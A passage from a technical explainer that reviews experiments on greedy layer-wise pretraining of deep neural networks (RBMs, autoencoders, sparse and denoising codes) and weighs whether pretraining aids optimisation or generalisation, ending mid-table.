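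The curves experiment makes it plausible that the document networks would also have failed without pretraining, but the architectures were not closely matched. The Reuters autoencoder with a ten-number code had seven hidden layers, while the curves autoencoder had eleven. Its narrowest hidden layer outside the code had 125 units, compared with 25 in the curves autoencoder, so error signals may have reached its lower layers more easily.

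## Which parts of the procedure matter

The Toronto experiments changed several things at once, so they could not show which part of greedy layer-wise pretraining helped. Bengio and colleagues suspected that three parts helped: training one layer at a time, training each layer without labels so that it preserves information about the input, and fine-tuning the whole network on the final task. They and later groups tested this by replacing one part and keeping the rest.

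### A matched comparison on MNIST

Bengio and colleagues trained five kinds of network on MNIST. Four had three hidden layers and differed mainly in how their weights were initialised. The fifth had one hidden layer and started from random weights. They then trained all five with the same supervised procedure, gradient descent on the cross-entropy. They used validation error to choose the layer sizes, typically between 500 and 1,000 units, and the penalty on large weights.

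| Source of the starting weights | Hidden layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| RBMs | 3 | 1.2% |
| Autoencoders | 3 | 1.4% |
| Supervised training, layer by layer | 3 | 2.0% |
| Random initialisation | 3 | 2.4% |
| Random initialisation | 1 | 1.9% |

The two Toronto papers lacked this comparison. When trained from random initialisation, the deep network made about 50 more mistakes than the shallow one on the 10,000 test images, which fit the general belief that extra layers did not help. Pretraining with RBMs halved the deep network's error, and the difference of 120 mistakes is far too large to be due to chance.

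The ranking of RBMs above autoencoders is much less secure. Bengio and colleagues regarded differences of more than 0.1 points as statistically significant, which is optimistic. The RBM network's lead of 20 mistakes amounts to two standard deviations only if the two networks shared at least 80 mistakes. Differences in tuning could also explain the lead. In their August 2006 report, an earlier version of the same paper, the RBM and autoencoder networks both had an error of 1.4%. The group had tried fewer settings for the RBM networks because they were slower to train.

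Supervised pretraining improved the deep network by 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for RBMs, and left it no better than the shallow one. Training layer by layer therefore helped a little by itself, but most of the benefit on this task came from doing it without labels.

### Autoencoders and simpler substitutes

The autoencoders in this comparison had one hidden layer each. For an input *x* with values between 0 and 1, such an autoencoder computes

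*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = σ(*Wᵀh* + *c*)

and training minimises the cross-entropy between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. The procedure then keeps *W* and *b* as the starting weights and biases of one layer of the deep network, discards *c*, and uses the values of *h* as the data for the next autoencoder. Ordinary backpropagation can train this small network, because the error signal only has to cross one hidden layer. Unlike an RBM's log-likelihood, the objective is also easy to compute, so it is possible to check on validation data when to stop.

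An autoencoder with a wide hidden layer could copy its input by using very small weights into that layer and very large weights out of it. The small weights keep the logistic units on the nearly straight part of their curve, and the large weights undo the shrinkage. Using the same matrix *W* in both directions rules out this combination. Bengio and colleagues found that networks whose layers did not get narrower still did well on new data, and suggested that the penalty on large weights and stochastic gradient descent had prevented copying.

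Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with an even simpler way to train a layer. Their logistic autoregression has no hidden units at all. It predicts each pixel from all the others:

*x̂ₖ* = σ(*bₖ* + Σⱼ≠ₖ *wₖⱼxⱼ*)

They then used these weights to initialise a hidden layer, although the training had not taken this use into account. After fine-tuning, the network had a test error of 1.85%, compared with 2.04% after supervised pretraining and 2.40% without pretraining. Larochelle and colleagues took the improvement over supervised pretraining as strong support for unsupervised learning. But the difference is only 19 mistakes, which is less than one standard error if the two networks had no mistakes in common, and the shallow network was almost as good at 1.93%. The result does show that a crude unsupervised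 method can do about as well as one that trains every layer to predict the labels.

The lowest test error in that study, 1.09%, came from adding together the updates from contrastive divergence and from reconstruction error. On six further splits of the data, each with its own 10,000 test images, this combination improved on RBMs alone by a statistically significant average of 0.1 points. One possible reason is that training an RBM does not push its hidden units to represent inputs that are independent of one another, because the visible biases can model those on their own. An autoencoder has to represent them to reconstruct the image, and a classifier may need them later.

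### Sparse codes

Yann LeCun's group in New York took a different approach to the copying problem. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues trained a layer to produce sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for any one input. A layer can then have more units than are needed to represent the data, because each image has to be built from only a few of them.

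For an image *x* with code *z*, their method minimises

E = ½|*z* − *Cx*|² + ½|*x* − *Dz̄*|²

where *C* is the encoder's weight matrix, *D* is the decoder's, and *z̄* is a sparse version of *z*. The first term measures how badly the encoder predicts the code, and the second how badly the decoder reconstructs the image. To get *z̄*, each code unit passes through a steep logistic function whose bias follows that unit's average input, so the unit switches on only when its input is unusually high.

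A steep logistic function is flat almost everywhere, so hardly any gradient would get back through it to the encoder. Ranzato and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the code directly:

1. The encoder makes a first guess at the code, *Cx*.
2. Gradient descent changes the code itself to lower E, with both matrices fixed.
3. The matrices *C* and *D* take a small step that lowers E for the improved code.

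The encoder gradually learns to predict good codes, so step 2 soon needs only about four iterations. After training, a single pass through the encoder is enough. On MNIST, the 196 code units became detectors for pen strokes, and adding a few strokes together could reproduce most digits.

Ranzato and colleagues used such features as starting weights for the first layer of a large convolutional network. With random initialisation, this network had a test error of 0.7% on MNIST, compared with 0.95% for a smaller network of the same design. Pretraining the first layer brought their best result slightly below the lowest error published until then. This gain was much smaller than those in fully connected networks, and only one layer was pretrained. The connections in a convolutional network already reflect useful knowledge about images, so pretraining may have less to add.

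### Denoising autoencoders

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, made copying useless by damaging the input. They reasoned that a good feature should depend on a pattern across many pixels, so it should survive the loss of some of them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed fraction ν of the input's components at random and set them to 0. The result is the corrupted input *x̃*.
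2. Compute the hidden units from the corrupted input, *h* = σ(*Wx̃* + *b*), and the reconstruction *z* from the hidden units.
3. Change the weights to lower the cross-entropy between the reconstruction and the original, undamaged input.

With ν = ¼, for example, step 1 would erase 196 of the 784 pixels in a digit. If one of them was white, with a value of 1, a network that copied its input would predict 0 there, and the loss for that pixel, −log 0, would be infinite. A prediction of 0.9 would give a loss of only −log 0.9, or 0.105. Erased pixels have the same value as black ones, so the autoencoder can only make that prediction from the surrounding pixels. It therefore has to learn how pixels depend on one another, even if its hidden layer is much larger than its input.

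The procedure corrupts a layer's inputs only while that layer is learning. Once trained, the layer receives clean inputs, and its outputs are corrupted afresh to train the next layer. Fine-tuning uses uncorrupted images. Unlike enlarging the training set with distorted copies, this method creates no extra labelled examples and uses no knowledge of how images are laid out.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, call stacking denoising autoencoders "a straightforward variation" on stacking ordinary ones. But in 2008 the group had reported a "surprising advantage" from corrupting the input on a set of difficult classification tasks, and wrote that a penalty on large weights had not given ordinary autoencoders a comparable improvement. What a layer's objective makes it learn evidently matters, but RBMs, autoencoders, sparse codes and denoising all worked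 well enough that none of them can be essential.

### Harder digits and shapes

Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) introduced those difficult tasks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*. Nearly every method does well on MNIST, so they made the digits harder to read by rotating them, putting them on backgrounds of random pixels or photographs, or both. They also added three shape tasks. Two involved telling tall rectangles from wide ones, drawn as outlines in one task and as patches of photographs in the other, and the third involved deciding whether a white region is convex. Training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 images, and each test set had 50,000, which keeps the margin of error to at most about 0.4 percentage points.

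The table gives test errors in per cent. The support vector machine used a Gaussian kernel.

| Task | Support vector machine | 1 layer, random initialisation | 1 layer, RBM | 3 layers, autoencoders | 3 layers, RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.94 | 3.46 | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 10.38 | 17.62 | 12.11 | 11.43 | 12.30 |
| Random-pixel background | 14.58 | 20.04 | 9.80 | 11.28 | 6.73 |
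| Photographic background | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.15 | 23.00 | 16.31 |
| Rotated, photographic background | 32.62 | 42.17 | 31.84 | 24.09 | 28.51 |
| Rectangle outlines | 2.15 | 7.16 | 4.71 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Photographic rectangles | 24.04 | 33.20 | 23.69 | 24.05 | 22.50 |
| Convex regions | 19.13 | 32.25 | 19.92 | 18.41 | 18.63 |

A pretrained network with three hidden layers had the lowest error on four of the eight tasks, and the support vector machine on three. Deep networks did especially well on images with distracting backgrounds, but the support vector machine beat them all on rotated digits. Larochelle and colleagues also tested NORB, a set of photographs of toys under varied lighting and from varied angles. The pretrained deep networks had errors of 48.0% and 51.6% on it, worse than the support vector machine (43.6%) and an ordinary shallow network (43.2%). The researchers attributed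 this to the size of the images, which limited how large a deep network they could fit in memory.

The table does not show the separate effects of depth and pretraining, because it includes no deep network trained from random initialisation. The results suggest that much of the gain came from pretraining a single layer. With one hidden layer, RBM pretraining cut the error on random-pixel backgrounds from 20.04% to 9.80%, and adding two more layers cut it to 6.73%. On photographic backgrounds, the extra layers did not reduce the error. Some of the gain from pretraining one layer may be due to network size, since the network without pretraining had at most 700 hidden units and the pretrained one could have far more.

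The 2009 study by Larochelle and colleagues filled the gap with a regenerated set of rotated digits. (Errors on the new set were lower overall, so they are not comparable with the 2007 figures.)

| Hidden layers | Random initialisation | Autoencoders | RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.22% | 11.43% | 10.47% |
| 2 | 10.63% | 9.88% | 9.54% |
| 3 | 11.98% | 9.22% | 8.80% |
| 4 | 11.73% | 9.20% | 8.83% |

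With random initialisation, adding a second layer reduced error a great deal, but adding a third increased it. With pretraining, the third layer also helped, and a fourth made no difference. Depth itself was useful, since three pretrained layers of 1,000 units had an error of 9.38%, while a single pretrained layer of 4,000 units, with slightly more weights in total, had 10.47%.

Pretraining improved the network with one hidden layer the most, by almost five points. The error signal in such a shallow network passes through too few layers for vanishing gradients to explain this, so pretraining must have done more here than compensate for depth.

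The layer trainer also has to suit the data. On digits with photographic backgrounds, Larochelle and colleagues compared three kinds of visible unit in the first RBM of an otherwise similar network. The test error was 20.29% with binary units, 21.36% with Gaussian units and 14.34% with truncated exponential units, which can take any value between 0 and 1 and so match the range of grey levels. The choice of unit mattered far more here than the choice between RBMs and autoencoders did on plain digits.

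### Labels during pretraining

In the supervised version of pretraining, each new hidden layer gets a temporary output layer that predicts the labels. These two layers are trained together while the layers below stay frozen. The procedure then discards the output layer, freezes the hidden layer and repeats these steps for the next one. Every layer is therefore trained on the final task from the start, which makes the poor result on MNIST somewhat surprising.

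Bengio and colleagues suggested that supervised layer-wise pretraining is "too greedy". A hidden layer trained this way keeps what the temporary output layer can use immediately. It may discard information about the label that becomes useful only after several more layers of processing, and later layers cannot recover it.

The pairwise method of computing the parity of 64 bits shows how this could happen. If the bits are random, even knowing the parities of 31 of the 32 pairs doesn't help predict the parity of all 64. A temporary output layer would therefore gain nothing from most of the progress towards the right solution, so nothing in supervised training would favour keeping that progress. An autoencoder might not discover pairwise parities either, but it would at least keep the bits. This is an extreme case, and nobody showed that the supervised layers in the MNIST experiment had lost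 information of this kind. The "too greedy" account is a plausible explanation of the result, but the experiment did not test it.

Unsupervised pretraining has the opposite weakness, because the distribution of the inputs may carry little information about how the target depends on them. Bengio and colleagues called such distributions "uncooperative" and gave the example of a normally distributed input *x* and a target equal to sin(*x*) plus noise.

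The remedy was to combine unsupervised and supervised training. For each example, the layer's weights are updated twice, once by contrastive divergence and once by the gradient of the prediction error from a temporary output layer. Doing this only in the first layer seemed sufficient, because information about the target that the first layer captured tended to persist in the layers above.

"Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks" reports tests of partial supervision on the cotton-futures task, which has 13 inputs, all averages of past returns or squared returns. In a network with Gaussian visible units, partial supervision reduced the test error from 35.8% to 31.4%. There were only 1,000 test examples, so the reduction is about two standard errors if the two networks' mistakes were independent. Training error fell even further, from 35.7% to 27.5%. With binary visible units, partial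 supervision reduced the test error by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. On the Abalone data, it made almost no difference for the network with Gaussian units.

Using labels in pretraining hurt on MNIST and helped on cotton, but the two experiments differed in method as well as data. Labels replaced the unsupervised objective on MNIST and were added to it on cotton. The group did not report results for partial supervision on MNIST or purely supervised pretraining on cotton. The results are consistent with a simple rule that a layer should generally keep information about its input, and that labels can help determine what it keeps when the inputs give little indication. Confirming this would require both missing experiments.

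### Training all the layers at once

Training one layer at a time requires choosing when to stop training each layer. Bengio and colleagues tried training all the layers at once, which leaves only one stopping point to choose. Each training example passes up through the whole stack, and every RBM updates its weights on the input it receives, so no layer is frozen. The method is still greedy because each layer is trained to model only its own input, regardless of the layers above. Some of the upper layers' early training is wasted because the features below them are still changing.

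Training all the layers together, without freezing the lower ones, reportedly worked at least as well as the original procedure, although no error rates were given. If that is right, training strictly from bottom to top is convenient but not necessary. The proof that extra layers improve a deep belief network does not cover this variant, because the proof requires the lower layers to be frozen.

In their 2009 study, Larochelle and colleagues went further and ran fine-tuning during pretraining, so that each hidden layer followed both its unsupervised gradient and the gradient from the labels. Test error on MNIST rose from 1.2% to 1.6% with RBMs and from 1.4% to 1.5% with autoencoders. Both results were still better than no pretraining, but the RBM networks lost a third of their advantage.

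To find out why, Larochelle and colleagues split training into two phases. In the first, all the hidden layers learned simultaneously without labels, while the output layer learned to classify from the features it received. In the second, they fine-tuned the whole network and either stopped or continued the unsupervised updates. Stopping them gave lower test error, and the improvement came quickly. Continuing them kept the network from lowering its supervised objective as far, even on the training set. They concluded that unsupervised training brings the weights near a good solution for classification, but that continuing it during fine-tuning keeps them from reaching that solution. They noted that this constraint might still be useful when labelled examples are scarce.

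Hinton's hybrid network reached 0.97% with a mixture of both gradients, but he introduced the mixture only after training a complete deep belief network, so his result need not contradict the point above. Larochelle and colleagues report that a larger supervised learning rate made the unsupervised updates less of a hindrance but usually made training unstable.

### Greedy training without fine-tuning

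Fine-tuning is the one part that all the successful versions shared. It could repair whatever the greedy stage got wrong, so the drawbacks of greedy training only show up without it. Researchers also have other reasons to avoid fine-tuning. It backpropagates through the whole network, which means keeping every layer's output in memory until the error signal returns, whereas greedy training does this for only one layer at a time. It is also hard to see how a brain could send precise error signals back through many layers.

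In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) gave a theoretical reason to expect layer-wise training to do worse than joint training. When a lower layer is trained alone, it is fitted to parts of the target that require more layers, and this distorts its features. In joint training, the higher layers fit those parts, which allows the lower layer's features to be corrected. They proved that joint training can efficiently learn certain hierarchical functions for which no efficient layer-wise method is known. The theorem covers particular kinds of network and target, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect on real images.

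Experimental results have been mixed. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon showed in 2019 that supervised greedy training can scale to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) reports that eleven-layer networks trained greedily performed about as well as ones trained end to end, with all the layers learning together from the start. However, the greedy networks needed temporary classifiers with several layers of their own. This fits the "too greedy" account well, because a deeper temporary classifier can use information that a single output layer would miss, which makes the layer being trained more likely to keep it. A deeper classifier also makes the training less local, because the error signal has to cross several layers again.

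Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, write that no previous layer-wise method had matched end-to-end training. Their method trains each layer with a temporary classifier and penalises the amount of information in the layer's output. They report results comparable to end-to-end training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Lyu and colleagues believe that greedy layers keep too much irrelevant detail. This seems to conflict with the idea that such layers fail because they discard too much, but both problems could exist, since a layer can lose useful information while keeping irrelevant detail.

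Mansur and Zylberberg's study, from October 2026, asked whether the cost depends on the shape of the network. They trained convolutional networks with four or eight layers on CIFAR-10 without labels, using an objective called Barlow Twins. The network receives two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different cropping and colours. The objective is

Σᵢ (1 − *Cᵢᵢ*)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Cᵢⱼ*²

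where *Cᵢⱼ* is the correlation between output *i* for one version and output *j* for the other. The first term makes each output agree across the two versions, and the second discourages different outputs from repeating the same information. End-to-end training ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Greedy training divided the same number equally among the layers, freezing each before the next began. Mansur and Zylberberg then classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features. No fine-tuning followed, so the score measures the features themselves.

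The networks ranged from a quarter of the width of a standard network to 32 times its width. All the settings, such as the learning rate, were those that worked best for end-to-end training, which if anything put greedy training at a disadvantage. The table shows the final accuracy of four-layer networks. Its middle column comes from a check in which the learning rate fell gradually to zero.

| Width | End to end, constant learning rate | End to end, falling learning rate | Greedy |
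|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 55.4% | 55.5% | 50.4% |
| 1× | 67.7% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| 2× | 72.1% | 71.4% | 67.7% |
| 4× | 75.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% |
| 8× | 77.3% | 77.9% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 75.4% | 77.1% | 78.3% |

At small and medium widths, a greedy network had to be about twice as wide to match one trained end to end. For instance, the greedy network at 2× matched the end-to-end network at 1×. This is a substantial disadvantage, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. It disappeared only because end-to-end training stopped improving at about 8×, while greedy training continued to benefit from extra width. At 32× the greedy network was ahead in all three runs, but it had about a thousand times as many weights as the 1× network.

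Part of that lead came from a decline in the other network. In one run at 32×, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.4% after 260 passes and then fell by two points. When Mansur and Zylberberg compared each network at its best moment, the average gap at this width was small. The results also varied with the set-up:

- With eight layers, greedy training almost caught up at 16×, the greatest width tested, but the best accuracy during training was still higher end to end.
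- With SimCLR, another unsupervised objective, end-to-end training kept a small lead even at 32×.
- On CIFAR-100, the widest greedy networks came out ahead, though in a single run.

They did not test supervised training, or networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

Mansur and Zylberberg had expected width to help because a wide layer has room to keep information that later layers might need, which is the "too greedy" account. The widest four-layer greedy network finished with a worse value of the training objective than its end-to-end counterpart, yet its features separated the classes better. Beyond a certain point, further progress on the objective made the end-to-end network's features less useful for classification. Another possible explanation for the greedy network's advantage is therefore that freezing the lower layers protected its features from this effect,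 although the study did not test that directly.

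## Training error against test error: the experiments of 2006 to 2010

If pretraining works by improving optimisation, it should lower training error. In Bengio and colleagues' matched comparison on MNIST, training errors differed so little that better optimisation could explain almost none of pretraining's benefit. All three kinds of pretrained network classified every training image correctly, and the deep network that started from random weights misclassified only 0.004% of them, or two images in 50,000. Yet the randomly initialised network made twice as many mistakes on test images as the network pretrained with RBMs.

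They called this "troubling", because they believed that pretraining mostly helps optimisation. Over the next four years, the Montréal group tested that belief in larger experiments and came to doubt it, at least for classifiers trained on a fixed set of images.

### A top layer of 20 units

Bengio and colleagues defended the optimisation explanation by arguing that near-zero training error could hide a failure to train the lower layers. The last hidden layer and the output layer together form an ordinary network with one wide hidden layer. If the top two hidden layers have 1,000 units each, this upper part has about a million weights, enough to fit 50,000 labelled images from almost any input that keeps the images distinct. Random initialisation may leave the lower layers in a poor state, so that they pass on a more or less random transformation of the image. The upper part could still learn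 the training labels from this transformation, but what it learned would not generalise well to new images.

This reply stretches the meaning of "optimisation". Judging by the error rates, gradient descent trained the network as a whole successfully with or without pretraining, and pretraining made a difference only on new images, as the generalisation explanation predicts. The reply's further claim, that the fault lies in the lower layers, needed its own test.

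Bengio and colleagues tested it by cutting the top hidden layer to 20 units. With 1,000 units in the layer below, the upper part has only about 20,000 weights, so it should be unable to fit the training set without good lower layers. The table shows both versions of the experiment.

| Source of the starting weights | Hidden layers | Training error, wide top layer | Test error, wide top layer | Training error, 20 units | Test error, 20 units |
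|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMs | 3 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders | 3 | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Supervised, layer by layer | 3 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Random initialisation | 3 | 0.004% | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Random initialisation | 1 | 0.004% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

With the narrow top layer, the deep network without pretraining misclassified about 295 training images, while the pretrained networks still misclassified none. Bengio and colleagues took this as clear confirmation of their hypothesis that pretraining essentially helps to optimise deep networks.

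The table gives mixed support to the optimisation explanation. The gap between training and test error is about 1.6 points with random initialisation and 1.5 points with RBM pretraining, so the lower training error could account for nearly all of the improvement in test error. But supervised pretraining also brought training error down to 0%, and test error fell only from 2.2% to 1.9%. RBM pretraining lowered test error further, to 1.5%, with no visible change in training error.

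The narrow layer also made the unpretrained deep network fit its training images much worse without raising its test error, which went from 2.4% to 2.2%. If a poor fit had been raising the test error, a worse fit should have raised it further, unless the smaller layer also reduced overfitting enough to offset the effect. In that case, overfitting must already have been part of the problem.

The figure of 0.59% is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found that results without pretraining varied extremely widely with the starting weights, so another set of runs might have produced a rather different number. They took this variation as a sign of an optimisation problem, but networks can also vary in how well they generalise.

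Their data on cotton futures arguably support the optimisation explanation better. Without pretraining, a network with two hidden layers had a training error of 45.2%, compared with 44.0% for logistic regression. A deep network that fits its training data worse than a linear classifier looks badly optimised. Pretraining with Gaussian visible units lowered the network's training error to 35.7%, and its test error also fell. On the Abalone data, by contrast, pretraining left the training error almost unchanged (4.23 without it and 4.25 with it).

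Larochelle and colleagues reported the 20-unit test again in 2009, with nearly the same figures. They kept the conclusion that pretraining makes optimisation easier but argued that it also acts as a form of regularisation. They pointed out that fine-tuning stops early, which keeps the final weights fairly close to the pretrained ones. Early stopping also turned out to undermine the 20-unit test.

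### What early stopping hides

Early stopping ends training when validation error reaches its minimum, whatever the training error is. It is itself a regulariser. If training makes τ updates with learning rate η, and the length of the gradient never exceeds *G*, the weights end up within a distance τη*G* of their starting point. Fewer updates keep them closer to that point, much as a penalty on large weights keeps them close to zero.

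With early stopping, a network's training error is measured when it stops improving on validation images, and may be far above the lowest it could reach. In an invented example, an unpretrained network has its lowest validation error after 20 passes, when its training error is 0.6%. With 80 more passes, it would overfit and reach a training error of 0.01%. A pretrained network keeps improving on validation images for 50 passes, when its training error is 0.05%, and this changes little with further training. Early stopping makes the pretrained network look better optimised (0.05% against 0.6%), although the other network would fit the training set more closely if both kept training. A difference in generalisation can therefore appear as a difference in training error, because a network that overfits sooner is stopped sooner.

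Erhan and colleagues therefore repeated the 20-unit test without early stopping. This time, pretrained networks had a higher training error than networks without pretraining, reversing the earlier result, but they still had a lower test error. Erhan and colleagues suggested that early stopping in the original experiment had kept the unpretrained networks from getting close to their minimum.

In the rerun, pretrained networks fit the training set worse but did better on new images. Only the generalisation explanation predicts this pattern, although the same experiment had seemed to favour optimisation in 2006. But the two versions used different measures. The 2006 table gives the percentage of misclassified images, while the rerun plots the cost (the average cross-entropy), which can differ even between networks that classify every image correctly. The rerun therefore doesn't show that pretrained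 networks misclassified more training digits.

The pretrained networks' higher training cost could also mean that their cost was falling more slowly. On MNIST, Erhan and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 passes and chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights by validation error, separately for networks with and without pretraining. A lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for the pretrained networks would by itself raise their training cost. The rerun is good evidence that pretraining was not needed to fit the training set, but weaker evidence that it leads to minima with a higher training cost.

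### Depth and 400 random starts

Earlier comparisons had used at most a handful of random seeds, the numbers that fix all the random draws in a run, so it was unclear how much the results depended on chance in the starting weights. Erhan and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, either from random initialisation or after pretraining with RBMs or denoising autoencoders. They first tried a grid of settings with ten seeds each, then ran the best settings with up to 400 more seeds for each depth.

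The grid for random initialisation combined three layer sizes, five learning rates and four strengths of the penalty on large weights, giving 60 settings. The grid for denoising autoencoders added five learning rates for pretraining, four levels of corruption and a choice of whether to use the same weights for encoding and decoding, giving 2,400 settings if the full grid was run. There were then more chances of finding a good setting with pretraining than without it. This probably matters little, because the difference in test error was large compared with the variation between seeds. With one hidden layer, the average test error was 1.81% without pretraining and 1.41% with it, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 percentage points in both cases.

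Without pretraining, adding layers helped up to two hidden layers, after which the average test error rose. The spread across runs also grew sharply, with more and more very bad runs. With pretraining, test error fell steadily up to four layers and its spread stayed about the same. Larochelle and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a reduced version of MNIST with 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The table shows their test errors, each with a margin of error below 0.2 points.

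| Hidden layers | Random initialisation | Autoencoders | RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.14% | 3.87% | 3.17% |
| 2 | 4.03% | 3.38% | 2.74% |
| 3 | 4.24% | 3.37% | 2.71% |
| 4 | 4.47% | 3.39% | 2.72% |

Erhan and colleagues concluded that greater depth makes gradient descent more likely to end in a poor "apparent local minimum", meaning a point where training makes no further noticeable progress. By "poor" they meant high test error. A network could do badly on new images because it got stuck at a high training cost or because it overfitted, so the effect of depth on test error fits either explanation.

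The evidence is less ambiguous for networks with five hidden layers, which failed to converge without pretraining but trained with it. Overfitting cannot explain a failure to converge, so pretraining solved an optimisation problem here. This had little practical use on MNIST, because pretrained networks with five layers did worse than those with four. The result also depends on the small random initial weights used as the baseline, and better initial weights might have prevented the failure.

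### Test cost at equal training cost

Erhan and colleagues also recorded each network's training cost and test cost after every pass through the data throughout fine-tuning, then plotted one against the other. Both costs start high. Training cost then falls, while test cost falls at first but may rise later as the network overfits. They drew 400 of these curves with pretraining and 400 without, for networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

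At the same training cost, pretrained networks systematically had a lower test cost than unpretrained ones. If pretraining had only helped optimisation, both would have followed the same curve of test cost against training cost, and the pretrained networks would have got further along it. With two or three hidden layers, the pretrained networks did not end with a lower training cost.

This experiment separates the two explanations better than any other on a fixed training set. It compares networks at the same training loss, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain the difference in test loss. The comparison also doesn't depend on when training stops, and it uses a measure that can still vary after training error reaches 0%. Someone who favours optimisation could still answer that the pretrained network has better-trained lower layers at the same overall loss. Erhan and colleagues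 accept that training error need not show how well the lower layers have learned. But the optimisation explanation is then no longer about the training objective, and it predicts the same results as the generalisation explanation.

In a related test, Erhan and colleagues took networks with three hidden layers and used RBMs to pretrain only the bottom layer, the bottom two or all three, leaving the remaining layers random. The more layers they pretrained, the higher the training cost was after the same number of passes. If pretraining mainly helped optimisation, each extra pretrained layer should have lowered that cost.

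Networks with one hidden layer were an exception. They reached a lower training cost after pretraining, which points to better optimisation. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the text reports the lower training cost twice. These networks also had a lower test cost at equal training cost, so pretraining seems to have helped both optimisation and generalisation. The benefit to optimisation is surprising, since vanishing gradients should matter least in networks this shallow.

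Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that their main hypothesis did not explain this exception and offered an additional hypothesis. Each pretrained layer may lose some information about the label, and that information may be harder to recover by fine-tuning several layers than by fine-tuning one. A stack of pretrained layers could then make the output layer's task harder, even though a single pretrained layer would make it easier. They suspected that RBMs in particular lose information this way, but they appear to have used denoising autoencoders in this comparison, so that part of the hypothesis would not apply. They did not test the rest of the hypothesis.

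The digit results also have to be reconciled with those for deep autoencoders, where pretraining greatly reduced training error. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the crucial difference is the narrow code in the middle of an autoencoder. But their own 20-unit classifiers also had a narrow layer, and pretraining did not lower the training cost of those networks in the rerun, so a narrow layer is not enough by itself. Perhaps the layer has to be narrow relative to what the task requires, and 20 units are more than enough to represent one of ten labels. The curves autoencoder was also much deeper, which may explain the difference just as well.

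### Narrow layers and weight penalties

Regularisation generally helps a large model more than a small one, which may already be too restricted. Erhan and colleagues used this to test the generalisation explanation in another way, training networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 units each.

Pretraining lowered test error at every depth in the larger networks but raised it in networks with very small layers. The pattern was much the same for RBMs and denoising autoencoders. It also appeared on Shapeset, a set of artificial 10 × 10-pixel images where the task is to tell triangles from squares of varying size, orientation and shade. Erhan and colleagues considered this pattern one of their two most compelling results, along with the comparison at equal training loss, and wrote that it seemed "incompatible with a pure optimization effect".

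Their explanation of the harm is plausible. An unsupervised layer learns the main ways in which the images vary, only some of which help identify the digit. A layer of 800 units can represent many of them, including the useful ones, but a layer of 25 has to leave most of them out, and its objective does not favour keeping the ones that help predict the label. For very small layers, random features might even predict the label better than the leading features of the images. Erhan and colleagues proposed checking this by measuring how much information each hidden unit carries about the label, but left that to future work.

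This account also explains why pretraining helped in the 20-unit test. Only the top layer was narrow in that test. The wide layers below could still represent features relevant to the label, and fine-tuning could then feed those features into the 20 units.

However, the layer-size experiment separates the explanations less cleanly than Erhan and colleagues thought. It does rule out the idea that pretraining always makes optimisation easier. But if pretraining gives a small layer the wrong features, gradient descent may get stuck at a high training loss, and this poor optimisation would raise test error. Erhan and colleagues describe the harm in terms of test error, which too much regularisation would also raise. Training losses for the smallest networks would help, but might not settle the matter, since a regulariser that restricts a small network too much would also raise its training loss.

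If pretraining is a regulariser, a simpler one might work as well. Erhan and colleagues trained networks without pretraining and added an L1 penalty, λ Σ|*w*|, or an L2 penalty, λ Σ*w*², to the training objective, where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the strength. A small penalty could help a little on MNIST, but far less than pretraining did.

This shows that pretraining does something that a general preference for small weights does not. Pretraining in fact makes the weights larger. Pretrained weights also come from the images themselves, whereas a penalty contains no information about what digits look like. The sizes of the pretrained weights were not enough to produce the benefit, since new random weights with the same distribution of sizes gave little or none of it. But the failure of the penalties is not evidence for the generalisation explanation over the optimisation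 one. If pretraining worked purely by improving optimisation, there would be no reason to expect a weight penalty to match it.

### The starting point as a prior

A regulariser usually appears as a term in the training objective. Pretraining changes only the starting weights, and fine-tuning minimises the same objective as it would without pretraining, so it isn't obvious how pretraining could be a regulariser. Erhan and colleagues explained this formally by treating the starting point as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training on the labels.

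They divide the space of possible weights into regions *Rₖ*, the basins of attraction of the supervised objective. Each basin has a volume *vₖ*. Let *rₖ* be the probability that random initialisation lands in basin *k*, and π*ₖ* the probability that pretraining does. Spreading each probability evenly over its basin gives, for any weights θ in *Rₖ*,

P(θ) = *rₖ* / *vₖ* without pretraining, and P(θ) = π*ₖ* / *vₖ* with pretraining

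The penalty is −log P(θ), so weights in a basin that the procedure rarely reaches have a high penalty. The table shows this for an invented case with two basins, each of volume 1.

| Basin | Chance of a random start there | Penalty | Chance of a pretrained start there | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.11 | 5% | 3.00 |
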